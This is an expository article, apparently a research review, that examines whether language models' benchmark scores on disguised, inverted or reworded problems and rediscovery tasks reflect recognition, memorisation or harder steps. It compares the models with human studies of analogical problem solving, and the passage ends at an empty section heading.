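Each instance appears in textbook wording and in three "costumes", everyday stories with the same mathematics. In one costume for graph colouring, a teacher divides students into as few groups as possible without putting two friends together. In another, someone plans birthday parties so that no two former partners attend the same one. In a costume for the knapsack problem, someone chooses sights to visit during a day in Paris. In one for the travelling salesman problem, someone seats UN representatives around a table with as little tension between neighbours as possible.

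Duchnowski and colleagues generated the instances at random, so no model could have memorised the answers, and they counted an answer as correct only if it was optimal. When asked to think step by step, GPT-4o solved 60.7 per cent of the colouring problems in their textbook form and, on average, 6.5 percentage points fewer when they were disguised. On the knapsack and travelling salesman problems, the disguises lowered its score by less than 2 points.

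The disguises seemed to lower GPT-4o's score much more when it had to write a program that passed the problem to an exact solver. Its score on graph colouring fell from 56.0 per cent to an average of about 12 per cent. But for one of the three disguises, 98.7 per cent of its programs crashed, which accounts for a good part of the drop, and a crash does not show whether the model had recognised the problem.

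Reasoning models solved costumed graph colouring problems, which restate the textbook problem in everyday terms, about as often as the textbook versions. DeepSeek-R1 solved every textbook instance and 97.1 per cent of the costumed ones, and Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode solved about 77 per cent of each. Duchnowski and colleagues searched the models' working for the name of the source problem or a closely related term, and found one in 97 per cent of the costumed instances for DeepSeek-R1. According to the paper, DeepSeek-R1 solves the everyday versions by recognising the textbook problem and then using strategies for it, which is how the translation argument assumes a solver works.

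DeepSeek-R1 named the travelling salesman problem in only 46 per cent of the disguised instances, and its score also dropped, from 34.7 per cent with textbook wording to 22.7 per cent with the disguise. Failure to recognise the problem may not explain the drop, because almost all of its failures on this problem, with either wording, were responses without a usable answer. When the researchers read 100 of its failed attempts across the dataset, 93 had reached the length limit before settling on a solution.

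Counting how often a model names the problem also misses some recognition, because a model can use a standard method without naming it. Qwen3 named the knapsack problem in 9 per cent of the disguised instances and only 10 per cent of the textbook ones, and it scored about the same on both.

### The same network, inverted

EHOP also contains inverted versions, which reverse the rules. In inverted graph colouring, no two *unconnected* points may share a colour. To keep the difficulty the same, Duchnowski and colleagues also replaced the network with its complement, in which two points are connected exactly when they were unconnected in the original.

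In a graph of four points, lines run from 1 to 3, 1 to 4, 2 to 3 and 2 to 4. Under the ordinary rule, two colours are enough, with red for points 1 and 2 and blue for points 3 and 4. The complement has two lines, from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4. Under the inverted rule, unconnected points must differ, so 1 and 2 must each differ from 3 and 4. These are the same requirements as before, so the same colouring works.

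In the notation of the translation argument, f swaps lines and gaps, and g does nothing, because the candidate solutions are the same in both versions. The disguise therefore preserves all of the problem's structure, and a solver who sees this can swap the lines and gaps back and run any published colouring method on the network.

The percentages below show how often each model found an optimal colouring. GPT-4o was told to think step by step, which the reasoning models do without being told.

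| Presentation | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Textbook wording | 60.7 | 100.0 | 77.3 |
| In costume (average of three stories) | 54.2 | 97.1 | 77.6 |
| Inverted, in textbook wording | 1.3 | 38.0 | 34.7 |
| Inverted, in costume (average) | 21.8 | 81.1 | 40.4 |

GPT-4o's score fell by 59.4 points, to almost nothing. In one sense recognition failed, because the model didn't find the translation, but many of its errors look like recognition of the wrong problem. With step-by-step prompting, 41 per cent of its wrong answers to inverted graph colouring would have been optimal for the ordinary problem. Duchnowski and colleagues play this explanation down because, with a different prompt, the figure averages only 10 per cent over the three problems. But that average combines 29 per cent for graph colouring with figures close to zero for the other two.

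DeepSeek-R1 mentioned graph colouring in every inverted instance in textbook wording, and on inverted problems it often added that this was not the textbook problem. Even so, half of its colourings under the textbook wording broke the inverted rule. When a story expressed the same rule, for instance that only friends may share a group, fewer than 1 per cent of its colourings broke it and its score rose to between 77 and 87 per cent. The story was easier even though it was further from the textbook. The textbook wording of the inverted rule differs from a very famous sentence by one short prefix, and the model's familiarity with that sentence apparently interfered with its answers.

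Qwen3's score fell by a similar amount for a different reason. None of its answers broke the inverted rule, but 65 per cent of its responses contained no usable answer, probably because the reasoning reached the length limit. With a solver to do the calculation, it got 76.0 per cent of the ordinary problems and 75.3 per cent of the inverted ones right, so it had evidently interpreted the rule correctly. DeepSeek-R1's score still fell from 91.3 to 51.3 per cent with a solver, mostly because its colourings broke the rule.

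Inversion doesn't always hurt performance this much. The inverted knapsack problem asks for the least valuable set of items that reaches a minimum weight, which amounts to choosing what to leave behind. GPT-4o solved 50.7 per cent of these problems, compared with 48.0 per cent of the ordinary ones.

### Reworded logic puzzles

*Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (Borah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports newer experiments that include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. The researchers collected four kinds of puzzle and reworded them in ways meant to leave the correct answer unchanged, for a total of 1,108 questions.

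| Puzzle | How the rewording works | GPT-5, original | GPT-5, reworded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logical deduction | Replaces a premise with a more convoluted one | 98% | 56% |
| Family relations | Describes a relative through a chain of other relatives | 52% | 46%, or 45% with a longer chain |
| Number series | Replaces numbers with planet names or codes | 77% | 60% |
| Directions | Adds detours that cancel out | 64% | 44% |

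Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5 lost 27 per cent of its score on average and GPT-4o lost 47 per cent. (These losses are relative, so a fall from 50 to 25 per cent counts as a loss of 50 per cent.) Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step reduced its average loss to 19 per cent, though on the logic questions this was partly because it scored lower on the originals.

Some of the rewordings add work as well as disguising the question. The detours in the direction puzzles are extra steps that the solver has to track, even if they cancel out in the end. A long chain of relatives takes more working out than "brother", even when the solver recognizes the family puzzle.

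Other rewordings are not quite equivalent to the original. Borah and colleagues illustrate their method by rewording "Humans are mammals" as a denial of this statement: if there is something that is not an animal, then there is a human who is not a mammal. In standard logic, denying "if P then Q" means that P is true and Q is false, so the new premise adds the claim that something is not an animal. They also replace "brother" with "sister-in-law's husband", but a sister-in-law can be your wife's sister, whose husband is not your brother. Two annotators checked every question, and two students scored close to 99 per cent on both versions. Such slips may therefore matter little for people, but a model that takes the wording literally could lose marks for them.

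The strongest disguise for the number series replaces each number with its MD5 hash, a string of 32 characters that a standard program computes from it. Nobody can calculate backwards from a hash to a number, so this is the kind of one-way translation that the proof allows for. But the number 4 always has the same hash, so a solver can recognise it from memory or hash small numbers until one matches. In one example in the paper, GPT-5 decoded the hashes, found the pattern, and correctly worked out that the missing number was 31. It then scored nothing because it answered 141, the number that would follow the end of the series.

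### Was the model reciting?

One explanation for a drop in performance is that the model never solved the original problem and only reproduced a solution it had seen in training. Duchnowski and colleagues lean towards this explanation for ordinary language models, which they think often recite when they appear to reason. It fits well with GPT-4o's answers to the colouring problem, which were correct for a different question from the one asked.

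The instances in EHOP were new, so the model can't be reciting their answers. If it is reciting anything, it would have to be a method, such as colouring the best-connected points first and giving each the first colour that none of its neighbours has. A person who has learned that method from a textbook also repeats it, and on the random instances it finds an optimal colouring 98 per cent of the time. The complaint against the model is therefore that it applies the method without checking whether the rule has changed.

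Borah and colleagues looked for memorisation more directly in Llama 3.1 8B, using a test that estimates whether a text was in a model's training data from the probability the model assigns to the text's least likely words. The test found more signs of memorisation in the reworded questions than in the originals, and they conclude that rewording makes the model rely more on memorised patterns. This seems doubtful, because the rewordings were new, so the model can hardly have trained on them, and the test may be responding to their odd style.

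Linguistics puzzles can also be used to test for memorisation. A typical puzzle lists sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations and asks the solver to translate further sentences. LingOly-TOO, a benchmark by Khouja and colleagues, changes the surface form of such puzzles to control for memorisation. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) instead deleted one of the example sentences and kept the rest of the wording unchanged. In a puzzle about Pali, for instance, only one example contains the word *hoti* ("is"), and two of the questions depend on that example. Of the 53 puzzles, all from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, 46 had at least one such indispensable example.

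Three leading models received the damaged puzzles and instructions to say if the information was insufficient. They rarely said so and often still answered correctly. They may have memorized the published puzzle, learned some Pali in training, or inferred the missing word from what was left. Majmudar and Filatova do not determine which. They also identify indispensable examples by whole words, so a solver could sometimes piece together a deleted word from parts of others. Still, the result shows that a correct answer need not come from the information in the task, which is a reason to be careful with the undisguised scores too.

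### Does it help to name the problem?

If a model fails only because it doesn't recognise the problem, telling it what the problem is should restore its score. Two of the studies tested this.

Valmeekam and colleagues told GPT-4 what every disguised term in Mystery Blocksworld meant, including that the objects are blocks and that "craves" means "is on top of". They also suggested that it work in terms of blocks and translate the plan back at the end. GPT-4's score rose to 10 per cent, still far below the 34 per cent it reached when the problems were stated in plain words. The researchers had expected a higher score, since language models are good at translating between equivalent descriptions.

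Duchnowski and colleagues gave GPT-4o a weaker hint, a sentence naming which of the three textbook problems the task probably resembled, such as graph colouring. In most conditions the gap between the textbook version and the others remained. On inverted graph colouring, GPT-4o solved 0.7 per cent without the hint and none with it. The hint may even have been harmful there, because it points to the ordinary rule and omits the step of inverting the network.

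For these two models, then, failure to recognise the problem explains only part of the drop, and perhaps a small part. A model that has been told which problem it faces can still make mistakes in translating the problem, solving it or translating the solution back. In neither study was a reasoning model told the problem, so it is unclear whether the same holds for newer models. DeepSeek-R1 usually recognised graph colouring without being told, and it had already named the problem when it struggled with the inverted rule.

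### Small errors in long plans

Unfamiliar words can also make each step a little harder, even for a solver that has understood the task. "Put block C on block B" almost implies its conditions, since anyone can picture why C must be in the hand and B must have nothing on top. With "overcome c from b", the solver has to look up the conditions in the prompt each time.

A small loss of accuracy at each step can produce a large drop overall. Suppose a plan has eight actions, the model gets each one right with the same probability, and a single mistake ruins the plan. Then o1-preview's 97.8 per cent success rate in plain words corresponds to 99.7 per cent reliability per action, its 52.8 per cent in disguise to 92.3 per cent, and its 37.3 per cent with random strings to 88.4 per cent. Real mistakes aren't independent, as this assumes, and a reasoning model can notice and correct some of them,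 but the calculation shows that a score can halve without the model losing track of the problem.

Other results from Valmeekam and colleagues fit this account. o1-preview took an average of 40 seconds on a plain instance, 83 on a disguised one and 111 on one with random strings, so it apparently did more work to reach the same plan. It never called a solvable plain instance impossible, but it made that mistake on 11.5 per cent of those with random strings. On larger problems in plain words, with plans of at least 20 actions, it solved only 23.6 per cent, so length alone reduced its accuracy more than either disguise did.

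The gradual decline that Debnath and colleagues found also looks more like difficulty building up than a sudden loss of recognition. However, the average would also decline gradually if different instances became unrecognisable at different points, and 40 instances are too few to tell which explanation is right.

All three explanations seem partly right, to degrees that vary with the model and the task. GPT-4o's trouble with inverted colouring is due in large part to reciting. The fall in o1-preview's scores seems to come more from harder steps. Failure of recognition alone is hard to find in these results, partly because only Duchnowski and colleagues checked the models' working for it.

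The source problems in these experiments are also easy to recognise. Graph colouring and Blocksworld appear in many textbooks, and their disguised versions fit on a page. A builder who disguises an obscure competition has a better chance of hiding it. But the newest models tested date from 2025, and the gap between GPT-4 and o1-preview on Mystery Blocksworld shows how quickly a disguise can stop working.

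## What have disguised machine learning tasks shown so far?

A machine learning competition comes with data files and a scoring rule, so a solver has much more to recognise than in a one-page puzzle. In 2024 Chan and colleagues disguised all 75 Kaggle competitions in MLE-bench by rewriting their descriptions. GPT-4o won medals about as often with the new descriptions as with the originals, and Chan and colleagues concluded that contamination had a minimal effect on their results. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because the rewriting hid very little and they report no test of whether GPT-4o could still recognise the competitions.

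### What the rewriting removed

Chan and colleagues deleted every reference to Kaggle and to the competition's name, and cut any text that an entrant did not strictly need. They also modified AIDE, the program that ran GPT-4o as an agent, so it could hide its own references to Kaggle. The paper prints the original and edited descriptions of the scalar-coupling competition.

| Removed | Kept |
| --- | --- |
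| The hosts (CHAMPS and four universities), the prizes and the dates | The goal of predicting the "scalar coupling constant" between pairs of atoms |
| An introduction to magnetic resonance and its uses | The scoring rule, in words |
| The formula for the score and its best possible value | The answer format, with the original row numbers from 2324604 onwards |
| A note that no pair containing fluorine needs a prediction | The name of every data file, such as `magnetic_shielding_tensors.csv` |
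| A warning that some files cover only the training molecules | A description of those files, including the four physical terms that add up to the constant |

A solver who knew the competition would probably recognise it from the first line. The translation argument's f and g change nothing here, so any published solution runs on the rewritten task without changes.

The rewriting may also have affected scores for reasons unrelated to recognition. Without the warning about the training molecules, an agent could build a model on measurements that it will not have for the test set. But a shorter description also contains less to distract the agent. A small loss from one cause could cancel a small gain from another.

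### Why equal scores are hard to interpret

AIDE repeatedly asks a model to write a solution, runs the code and builds on earlier solutions, for up to 24 hours per competition. An attempt earns a medal if its score would have won at least bronze on the old leaderboard, which means placing in the top 10 per cent in a competition with 1,000 or more teams. GPT-4o won a medal in 8.5 ± 0.6 per cent of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4 ± 1.0 per cent with the rewritten ones.

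Chan and colleagues reason that if GPT-4o had been reproducing solutions to familiar problems, hiding where the problems came from should have lowered its score. This reasoning holds only if the rewriting stopped GPT-4o from recognising the problems. If it recognised all 75 competitions in both versions, any help from public solutions would have raised both scores equally.

GPT-4o could also have used a public method without thinking of any particular competition. Labelled photographs suggest fine-tuning a network already trained on photographs, and a table of numbers suggests decision trees. Winning entries have used both methods for years, and rewriting the descriptions does not change the photographs or the tables.

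A third possibility is that GPT-4o knew the winning methods but could not carry them out. In the main experiment, only 54.9 per cent of its attempts ended with a valid submission, and an agent whose code crashes or runs out of memory gains little from knowing a winning method. o1-preview was better placed to benefit from a remembered method, since it produced valid submissions in 82.8 per cent of its attempts and won medals in 16.9 per cent, but the researchers tried the rewritten descriptions only with GPT-4o.

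The result is evidence against one kind of contamination, in which a model can retrieve a memorised solution only if the task description names the competition, or at least includes the word "Kaggle". Chan and colleagues say that they cannot rule out subtler effects and make no guarantees about future models.

### How large a drop could have gone unnoticed?

In the paper's main results, ± denotes one standard error, which measures how much an average typically varies from one set of runs to the next. The table for the rewriting experiment does not define the symbol, but its numbers are consistent with the same meaning. GPT-4o tried each rewritten competition ten times, for a total of 750 attempts. If these attempts were independent, a medal rate of 8.4 per cent would have a standard error of about 1.0 percentage points.

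The difference between the two medal rates then has a standard error of √(0.6² + 1.0²), or about 1.2 points. The observed drop was 0.1 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a rise of 2.2 points to a drop of 2.4. A drop of 2.4 points would mean that GPT-4o lost 28 per cent of its medals because of the rewriting. An experiment this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop of about 3.3 points, or 38 per cent of the medals.

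GPT-4o won so few medals in many of the competitions that they could hardly have shown a drop. It won medals in 19.0 per cent of its attempts at the 22 competitions that the researchers rated low in complexity, but in only 3.2 per cent at the 38 of medium complexity. About two-thirds of its medals came from the low-complexity group. In 11 of the 19 types of competition that the paper lists, including object detection and image segmentation, it never won a medal, so disguising those competitions could not have lowered its medal count.

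Medals are also a coarse measure. If the rewriting had lowered an entry in a large competition from the top 30 per cent of the leaderboard to the top 60 per cent, the medal count would not have changed. Comparing the raw scores in each competition would have been more sensitive.

### Other signs of public solutions

Chan and colleagues also tested for contamination without disguising the competitions. They estimated how familiar each competition was to GPT-4o's base model, the version not yet trained as an assistant. To do this, they averaged the probability the model gave to each successive piece of text on the competition's main page and in its five most popular discussion posts, which were typically written by winners. GPT-4o did not score better on the competitions that were more familiar by this measure.

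This is some evidence against a strong effect, although familiarity is difficult to measure because a model also gives high probability to predictable prose it has never seen. Famous competitions leave behind the most text to learn from, but they may also have had stronger entrants, which would raise the standard for gold against which the researchers measured GPT-4o's score.

The comparison with public notebooks found no copied code in the medal-winning submissions either, but it can easily miss a borrowed strategy.

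Two other observations weakly suggest the opposite. The models won medals in competitions that ended between 2013 and 2022 but struggled with later ones. This could be because they relied on solutions that had been public for longer, but the later competitions are also often harder, according to the paper. When the researchers tried to test Gemini 1.5 Pro, a filter repeatedly blocked its output for "recitation", or repeating existing text. Stock code that appears in thousands of public notebooks might trigger such a filter, so this does not show that Gemini was copying a winning solution.

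### Public competitions in newer work

Researchers still test agents on public Kaggle competitions. In *AGENTGA*, Tan, Chin and Zhang (2026) describe a system that runs many agents in succession on the same task and lets later agents inspect the files of earlier successful ones. They tested it on 16 competitions with tabular data, including House Prices and Bike Sharing Demand, and submitted the final predictions to Kaggle for official ranking. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the system ranked above 71.1 per cent of human teams on average, compared with 57.6 per cent for AIDE with the same model.

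The model may have learned from solutions that contestants published after the competition, which the human teams did not have while competing. Ranking above 71 per cent of those teams therefore does not show that the system would do as well in a new competition.

The comparison with AIDE is safer because both systems use the same model, and therefore the same training data. It does not remove the problem altogether, since the new system used far more computation than AIDE, and a longer search gives more opportunities to try whatever the model has memorized.

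Tan and colleagues also ran AutoGluon, which trains and combines standard models without using a language model. It ranked above 57.9 per cent of the teams, about the same as AIDE, although it cannot recognise a competition or draw on winners' posts. Its developers built in general methods that apparently work well on many kinds of tables. Hiding only the name and subject of such a competition would make no difference to AutoGluon, and might make little difference to an agent that used the same methods.

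### Rediscovery tasks and FIRE-Bench

Test builders can also set a rediscovery task, in which they state a published study's question openly but withhold its findings. The agent may recognise the subject, but the builders hope it will find the answer by experiment, even if the paper was in its training data.

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has 30 core tasks of this kind, each based on a paper about how language models behave. The researchers chose studies that use public data and models, need no more than 24 hours on modest hardware, and report specific findings. They used GPT-5 Pro to break each paper into a tree, with the main research question at the top, narrower questions below it and experiments at the bottom. They then picked an experiment behind one of the paper's main figures or tables and gave the agent the question one level above it. The agent also received the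 datasets and the evaluation criteria, but not the experiment's design or result.

One task is to determine how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. The task comes from *Lost in the Middle*, which found that accuracy is highest when the information is at the beginning or end and lowest when it is in the middle. Many people who work with language models could give this answer without running an experiment.

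To score a task, a language model splits the agent's conclusion and the published finding into single claims and matches them. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that match the published ones, and recall is the share of the published claims that the agent found. The F1 score combines the two on a scale of 0 to 100. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, had the highest average F1 score, 46.7. OpenAI's Codex reached 41.9 with GPT-5, and the open-source agent OpenHands reached 37.9 with GPT-5 and 31.9 with o4-mini. Most of these runs date from August 2025, so the scores are out of date as a measure of current agents.

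### Did the agents remember the papers?

Some of the failures suggest that the agents were not simply repeating what they had read. For the three highest-scoring agents, about two-thirds or more of the false claims contradicted the published finding. An agent that recalled the finding and relied on it would be unlikely to report the opposite.

A task on racial bias in medical reports supports the same conclusion. The original researchers first removed every indication of race from the patients' notes, then added a single racial label and compared the model's predictions. All four agents skipped the first step and added labels to notes that still contained other clues to race. None scored above 34.2, and two scored zero. If any agent recognised the study, it apparently did not recall the design or did not use it.

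The highest scores are harder to interpret. The best agent scored 91.7 on the *Lost in the Middle* task. Wang and colleagues attribute such results to a simple experimental procedure, but the finding is also famous, which could have helped. OpenHands with o4-mini averaged only 57.0 on the same task, with a standard deviation of 40.5 over three runs, so if it knew the finding, that was not enough for it to succeed reliably.

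Wang and colleagues looked for contamination by comparing each model's scores on tasks from papers published before and after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. Because older papers might also be easier, they compared only tasks they had rated equally difficult. The table gives the average F1 scores, with the number of tasks in brackets.

| Agent and difficulty | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
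| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenHands with o4-mini, easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) |
| OpenHands with o4-mini, medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) |
| OpenHands with o4-mini, hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) |
| OpenHands with GPT-5, easy | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| OpenHands with GPT-5, medium | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| OpenHands with GPT-5, hard | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

The older papers have the higher average in three rows and the newer ones in the other three, so neither group has a consistent advantage. But there are too few tasks to rule out a substantial one. Averaging the three differences for GPT-5, with more weight on the levels where both groups have several tasks, puts the older papers about 7 points ahead. The 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly −7 to 22 points, and 22 points would be more than half of this agent's average score. For o4-mini, the same calculation gives an advantage of less than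 1 point.

The researchers acknowledge that the cutoffs are approximate, that nobody outside the companies knows what the models trained on, and that the groups are small. They report the same general pattern for a larger set of 40 tasks. The comparison above leaves out Claude Code, the agent with the best score. The researchers left web access open because they considered blocking it infeasible for the commercial agents. They inspected records of the runs and saw no agent looking up its source paper.

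They also argue that the format offers some protection, since an agent that has read the paper must still write working code, run it and draw conclusions from the output. The instructions require this, but the score compares only the final conclusion with the published finding. An agent that remembered the finding could run a poor experiment, interpret the results using what it already knew, and still receive full marks.

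### Station's three rediscoveries

A more recent test requires evidence as well as the right conclusion. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) took the questions for three rediscovery tasks from talks at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The source papers are Bush and colleagues (2025) on planning in a game-playing system; Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026) on the outputs of language models; and Sharma and colleagues (2026) on memory in recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time.

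Six agents work in parallel in an environment called Station. Three use Gemini 3.1 Pro, two use Claude Opus 4.8 and one uses GPT-5.5. They choose their own directions, run experiments, and write papers for one another to read. One agent becomes a supervisor and makes the others keep to a chosen direction for at least 60 rounds. All of them must regularly review their work as an outside expert would. The agents work for 300 rounds without web access, and then another agent writes up the findings.

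Before any run, Du and Chung divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 items. After each run, GPT-5.5 judged which items the final report stated and supported with evidence. An author of the planning paper checked 66 of these judgments without knowing which system had written each report, and agreed with 64. For comparison, two other research systems, OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2 and the open-source AI Scientist-v2, worked on the same questions for at least as much total experiment time. Du and Chung ran AI Scientist-v2 with each of the three models.

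| Question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does a system trained to play a box-pushing game form plans internally? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Can one predict a language model's outputs for one text from its outputs for others? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How do recurrent networks represent time and forget old inputs? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |

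Station recovered 62.7 per cent of the items on average. The models' knowledge cutoffs range from January 2025 to January 2026, and the planning paper came out in April 2025, so Du and Chung say they cannot rule out that the models had already seen it. Station did best on this paper, the oldest, as one would expect if the models had read it. But three tasks are too few to show a trend, and the task with the lowest score was also the only one in which the agents had to train the networks themselves.

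Du and Chung give reasons to doubt that memory explains the results. The other two systems used some of the same models and found far less, so having the knowledge in a model was evidently not enough. A remembered finding also gets no credit without an experiment to support it. However, this second argument partly weakens the first. The other systems may have scored low because their experiments were poor, in which case their scores are weak evidence of what their models remembered. Station could then have benefited from the same memories because it was better at turning them into experiments.

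Asking the models directly for the findings would be a better test of memory. Du and Chung report that this failed to recover most of the findings, but they give no numbers, so it is hard to tell how much of Station's score could have come from memory or guessing. If this test also required experimental evidence, it would have missed findings that a model knew but could not demonstrate.

Other details suggest that memory was at most part of the explanation. Station's agents did not discover that the game-playing system plans both forwards from the boxes and backwards from their targets, although this is one of the planning paper's findings. When Du and Chung removed the supervisor and the regular reviews but kept the same models, recovery on this task fell from 75.8 to 57.9 per cent, so the working arrangements also seem to have mattered.

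Du and Chung also gave Station two questions without choosing a paper to rediscover. One concerned "subliminal learning", in which a language model picks up a trait, such as a preference for cats, by training on number sequences from another model that has it. Station's agents found that the trait transferred most strongly when the training method allowed changes of intermediate complexity to the model. Nief and colleagues reported the same pattern in June 2026, after the cutoffs of the agents' models, so the agents cannot have learned it from that paper. This is better evidence of independent discovery than the three rediscovery tasks, though it comes from a single run, and the researchers screened its findings by hand for interesting results. In July 2026 Lawrence Feng reported that the pattern disappears with enough data and a suitable learning rate for each setting, so the agents and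 Nief's team may both have found an artefact of how they trained the models.

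## Is recognising the problem a research skill or contamination?

An agent that recognises a published problem and reuses its solution may be showing research skill or contamination, depending mostly on what the tester claims to measure. Scientists call it good work when a colleague notices that a new problem is an old one in other words and looks up the solution. But people who test agents on published problems usually treat an agent's memory of the source paper as a threat to the result.

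### Looking for a related problem

The mathematician George Pólya advised people with a geometry problem to look for an analogous problem within geometry, as Gick and Holyoak note in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980). Scientists have also drawn analogies from much more distant subjects. Gick and Holyoak's examples include the planetary model of the atom and the "billiard ball" model of gases.

People in technical fields routinely reduce new problems to old ones. Someone who sees that exam timetabling is a graph-colouring problem can use a textbook method, and the resulting timetable is just as good. An agent that recognises a problem about molecules in a description of steel frames has done much the same thing, so a benchmark that penalised it for this would be a poor measure of research ability.

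This defence would be weak if recognition were trivial. Experiments on people suggest that it is often the hardest part.

### The general and the tumour

Gick and Holyoak used a problem devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker, in which a doctor must use rays to destroy a patient's inoperable stomach tumour without destroying healthy tissue. Strong rays would destroy both the tumour and the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. One good solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

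The researchers then wrote a story with a matching solution. A general wants to capture a fortress, but the roads to it contain mines that explode when a large force crosses them. He splits his army into small groups and sends each down a different road, so that they all reach the fortress together.

In one experiment, 50 students saw only the medical problem. Another 47 read the story first, could look back at it, and were told that it might contain a hint. In the first group, 8 per cent thought of converging rays, compared with 76 per cent in the second.

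The students who had the story already knew it was relevant, so they did not have to notice the likeness themselves. To test whether people would notice it unaided, Gick and Holyoak presented the story as part of a memory test. Students memorised three stories, with the fortress story in the middle, and then moved on to the medical problem. Only some were told that one of the stories might help. In a further experiment, the researchers dropped the two irrelevant stories and gave everyone the hint after a first attempt.

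| What the students had | Proposed converging rays |
| --- | --- |
| No story | 8% of 50 |
| The story at hand, with a hint | 76% of 47 |
| Three memorised stories, no hint | 20% of 15 |
| Three memorised stories, with a hint | 92% of 12 |
| One memorised story, before the hint | 43% of 37 |
| The same 37 students, after the hint | 76% |

The 20 per cent is three of the 15 students. Two of the three gave incomplete solutions and reported that they had not thought of using the stories, so perhaps only one student noticed the likeness. Forgetting does not explain this, since the students without the hint had recalled the fortress story about as well as those with it.

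These groups are small, but later work supports the pattern. Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that the hint helped significantly. Pedone and colleagues (2001) summarise the typical result: about 10 per cent of people solve the problem with no story, about 30 per cent solve it with a story, and roughly another 50 per cent solve it once they are given the hint.

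Psychologists take this as evidence that noticing a likeness and using it are separate abilities. Novick and Holyoak (1991) distinguish retrieval, in which the solver recalls a relevant earlier problem, from mapping, in which the solver matches its parts to those of the new problem. A hint removes the need for retrieval but not for mapping, so comparing people with and without a hint shows how much of the difficulty lies in retrieval. For most of these students, retrieval was the harder part. GPT-4 had the opposite difficulty with Mystery Blocksworld. It still failed on most instances after the researchers explained what every word stood for.

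Mapping can be hard for people too. In another version of the story, the general uses the same solution for a different problem. He has to put on a parade that the whole country can see, so he sends small groups down different roads. Only 49 per cent of students who read this version and got the hint proposed converging rays.

Recognising a problem also has drawbacks. Students who read the fortress story offered 1.2 other proposals on average, compared with 2.1 for students who read nothing, so a good analogy seems to have made them less likely to think of other solutions. A bad analogy can also mislead people. For example, when Gick and Holyoak asked students to solve the general's problem themselves, 24 suggested sending small groups one after another. Ten of them then suggested spreading the rays out over time, which doesn't work because the tumour and the healthy tissue still receive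 the same dose. A researcher who recognises an old problem still has to check that its solution works in the new case.

### Monsters and globes

The fortress story and the tumour problem are only loosely alike. For example, the story includes many roads, but the medical problem doesn't include multiple paths to the tumour, so the solver has to think of them. A disguised benchmark task is usually a much closer copy of its source, and psychologists have also studied close copies.

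The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs. The solver moves one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. In the 1970s Hayes and Simon rewrote it as stories about three monsters holding globes. Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, give the rules of two versions:

- In the "move" version, the monsters pass globes to one another. The globes correspond to the discs and the monsters to the pegs.
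- In the "change" version, each monster keeps its globe and changes the globe's size. Here the monsters correspond to the discs, and the three sizes correspond to the pegs.

Both versions have the same possible positions and moves, but people took about twice as long to solve the change version. In a 1985 follow-up with more versions, the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, the original puzzle with discs and pegs.

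Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute these differences to memory load. In the move version, the solver compares globes as they are, while in the change version the solver must imagine a globe at its new size before comparing it with the others. The medium also matters. In *Thinking With a Mouse*, people who could manipulate the puzzle directly solved the change version in half the time taken by people using paper and pencil. Much of the difficulty that a disguise adds for a human solver may therefore have little to do with recognition, as seemed to be the case for o1-preview.

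Practice on one version of a puzzle is also slow to help with another. In *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000), people practised on a move version and then tried a change version three times. The practice made no difference on their first attempt and helped only by the third. The translation argument shows that a solution carries over between such puzzles, but a person who has just found one may not see how.

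### How physicists sort problems

Even if people rarely notice structural similarities between different subjects, experts might notice them within their own. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), Chi, Feltovich and Glaser gave 24 textbook mechanics problems to eight advanced physics doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course. They asked the students to sort the problems, without pencil or paper, by how they would solve them.

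Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average, but they grouped the problems differently. All eight undergraduates put two problems about rotating discs together, and seven of them paired two problems about blocks on slopes. Six of the eight doctoral students paired problems that looked nothing alike but could be solved using the law of conservation of energy. The doctoral students also took longer over the first sort, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

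Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems in which the objects and the relevant law varied separately. Two of the problems were identical except for the question at the end, which changed the law the solver needed. One undergraduate sorted entirely by surface features and labelled two problems "Conservation of Energy" because their stories mentioned energy, although solving them required conservation of momentum. A physics professor's piles matched the researchers' classification for all but one problem. These are single cases, and the professor had spent a long time thinking about how to solve the problems beforehand, but the results agree with the first study.

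The ability to see past a problem's wording appears to grow with expertise. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that novices often use worked examples from the same field as guides, but that people much more rarely transfer solutions unprompted between fields that look different. Novices may need practice to do better. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, proposed that people transfer a solution more easily once they have drawn a general scheme from concrete examples, which is roughly what a physics education provides.

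But some recognition takes much less work than this. Chi and colleagues cite an experiment in which college students classified algebra problems very quickly, sometimes from the first phrase alone. The words "a river steamer" are enough to suggest a problem about going upstream and downstream. A model that identifies the scalar-coupling competition from the file name `magnetic_shielding_tensors.csv` is acting more like the students than the professor.

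### Why retrieval does not show invention

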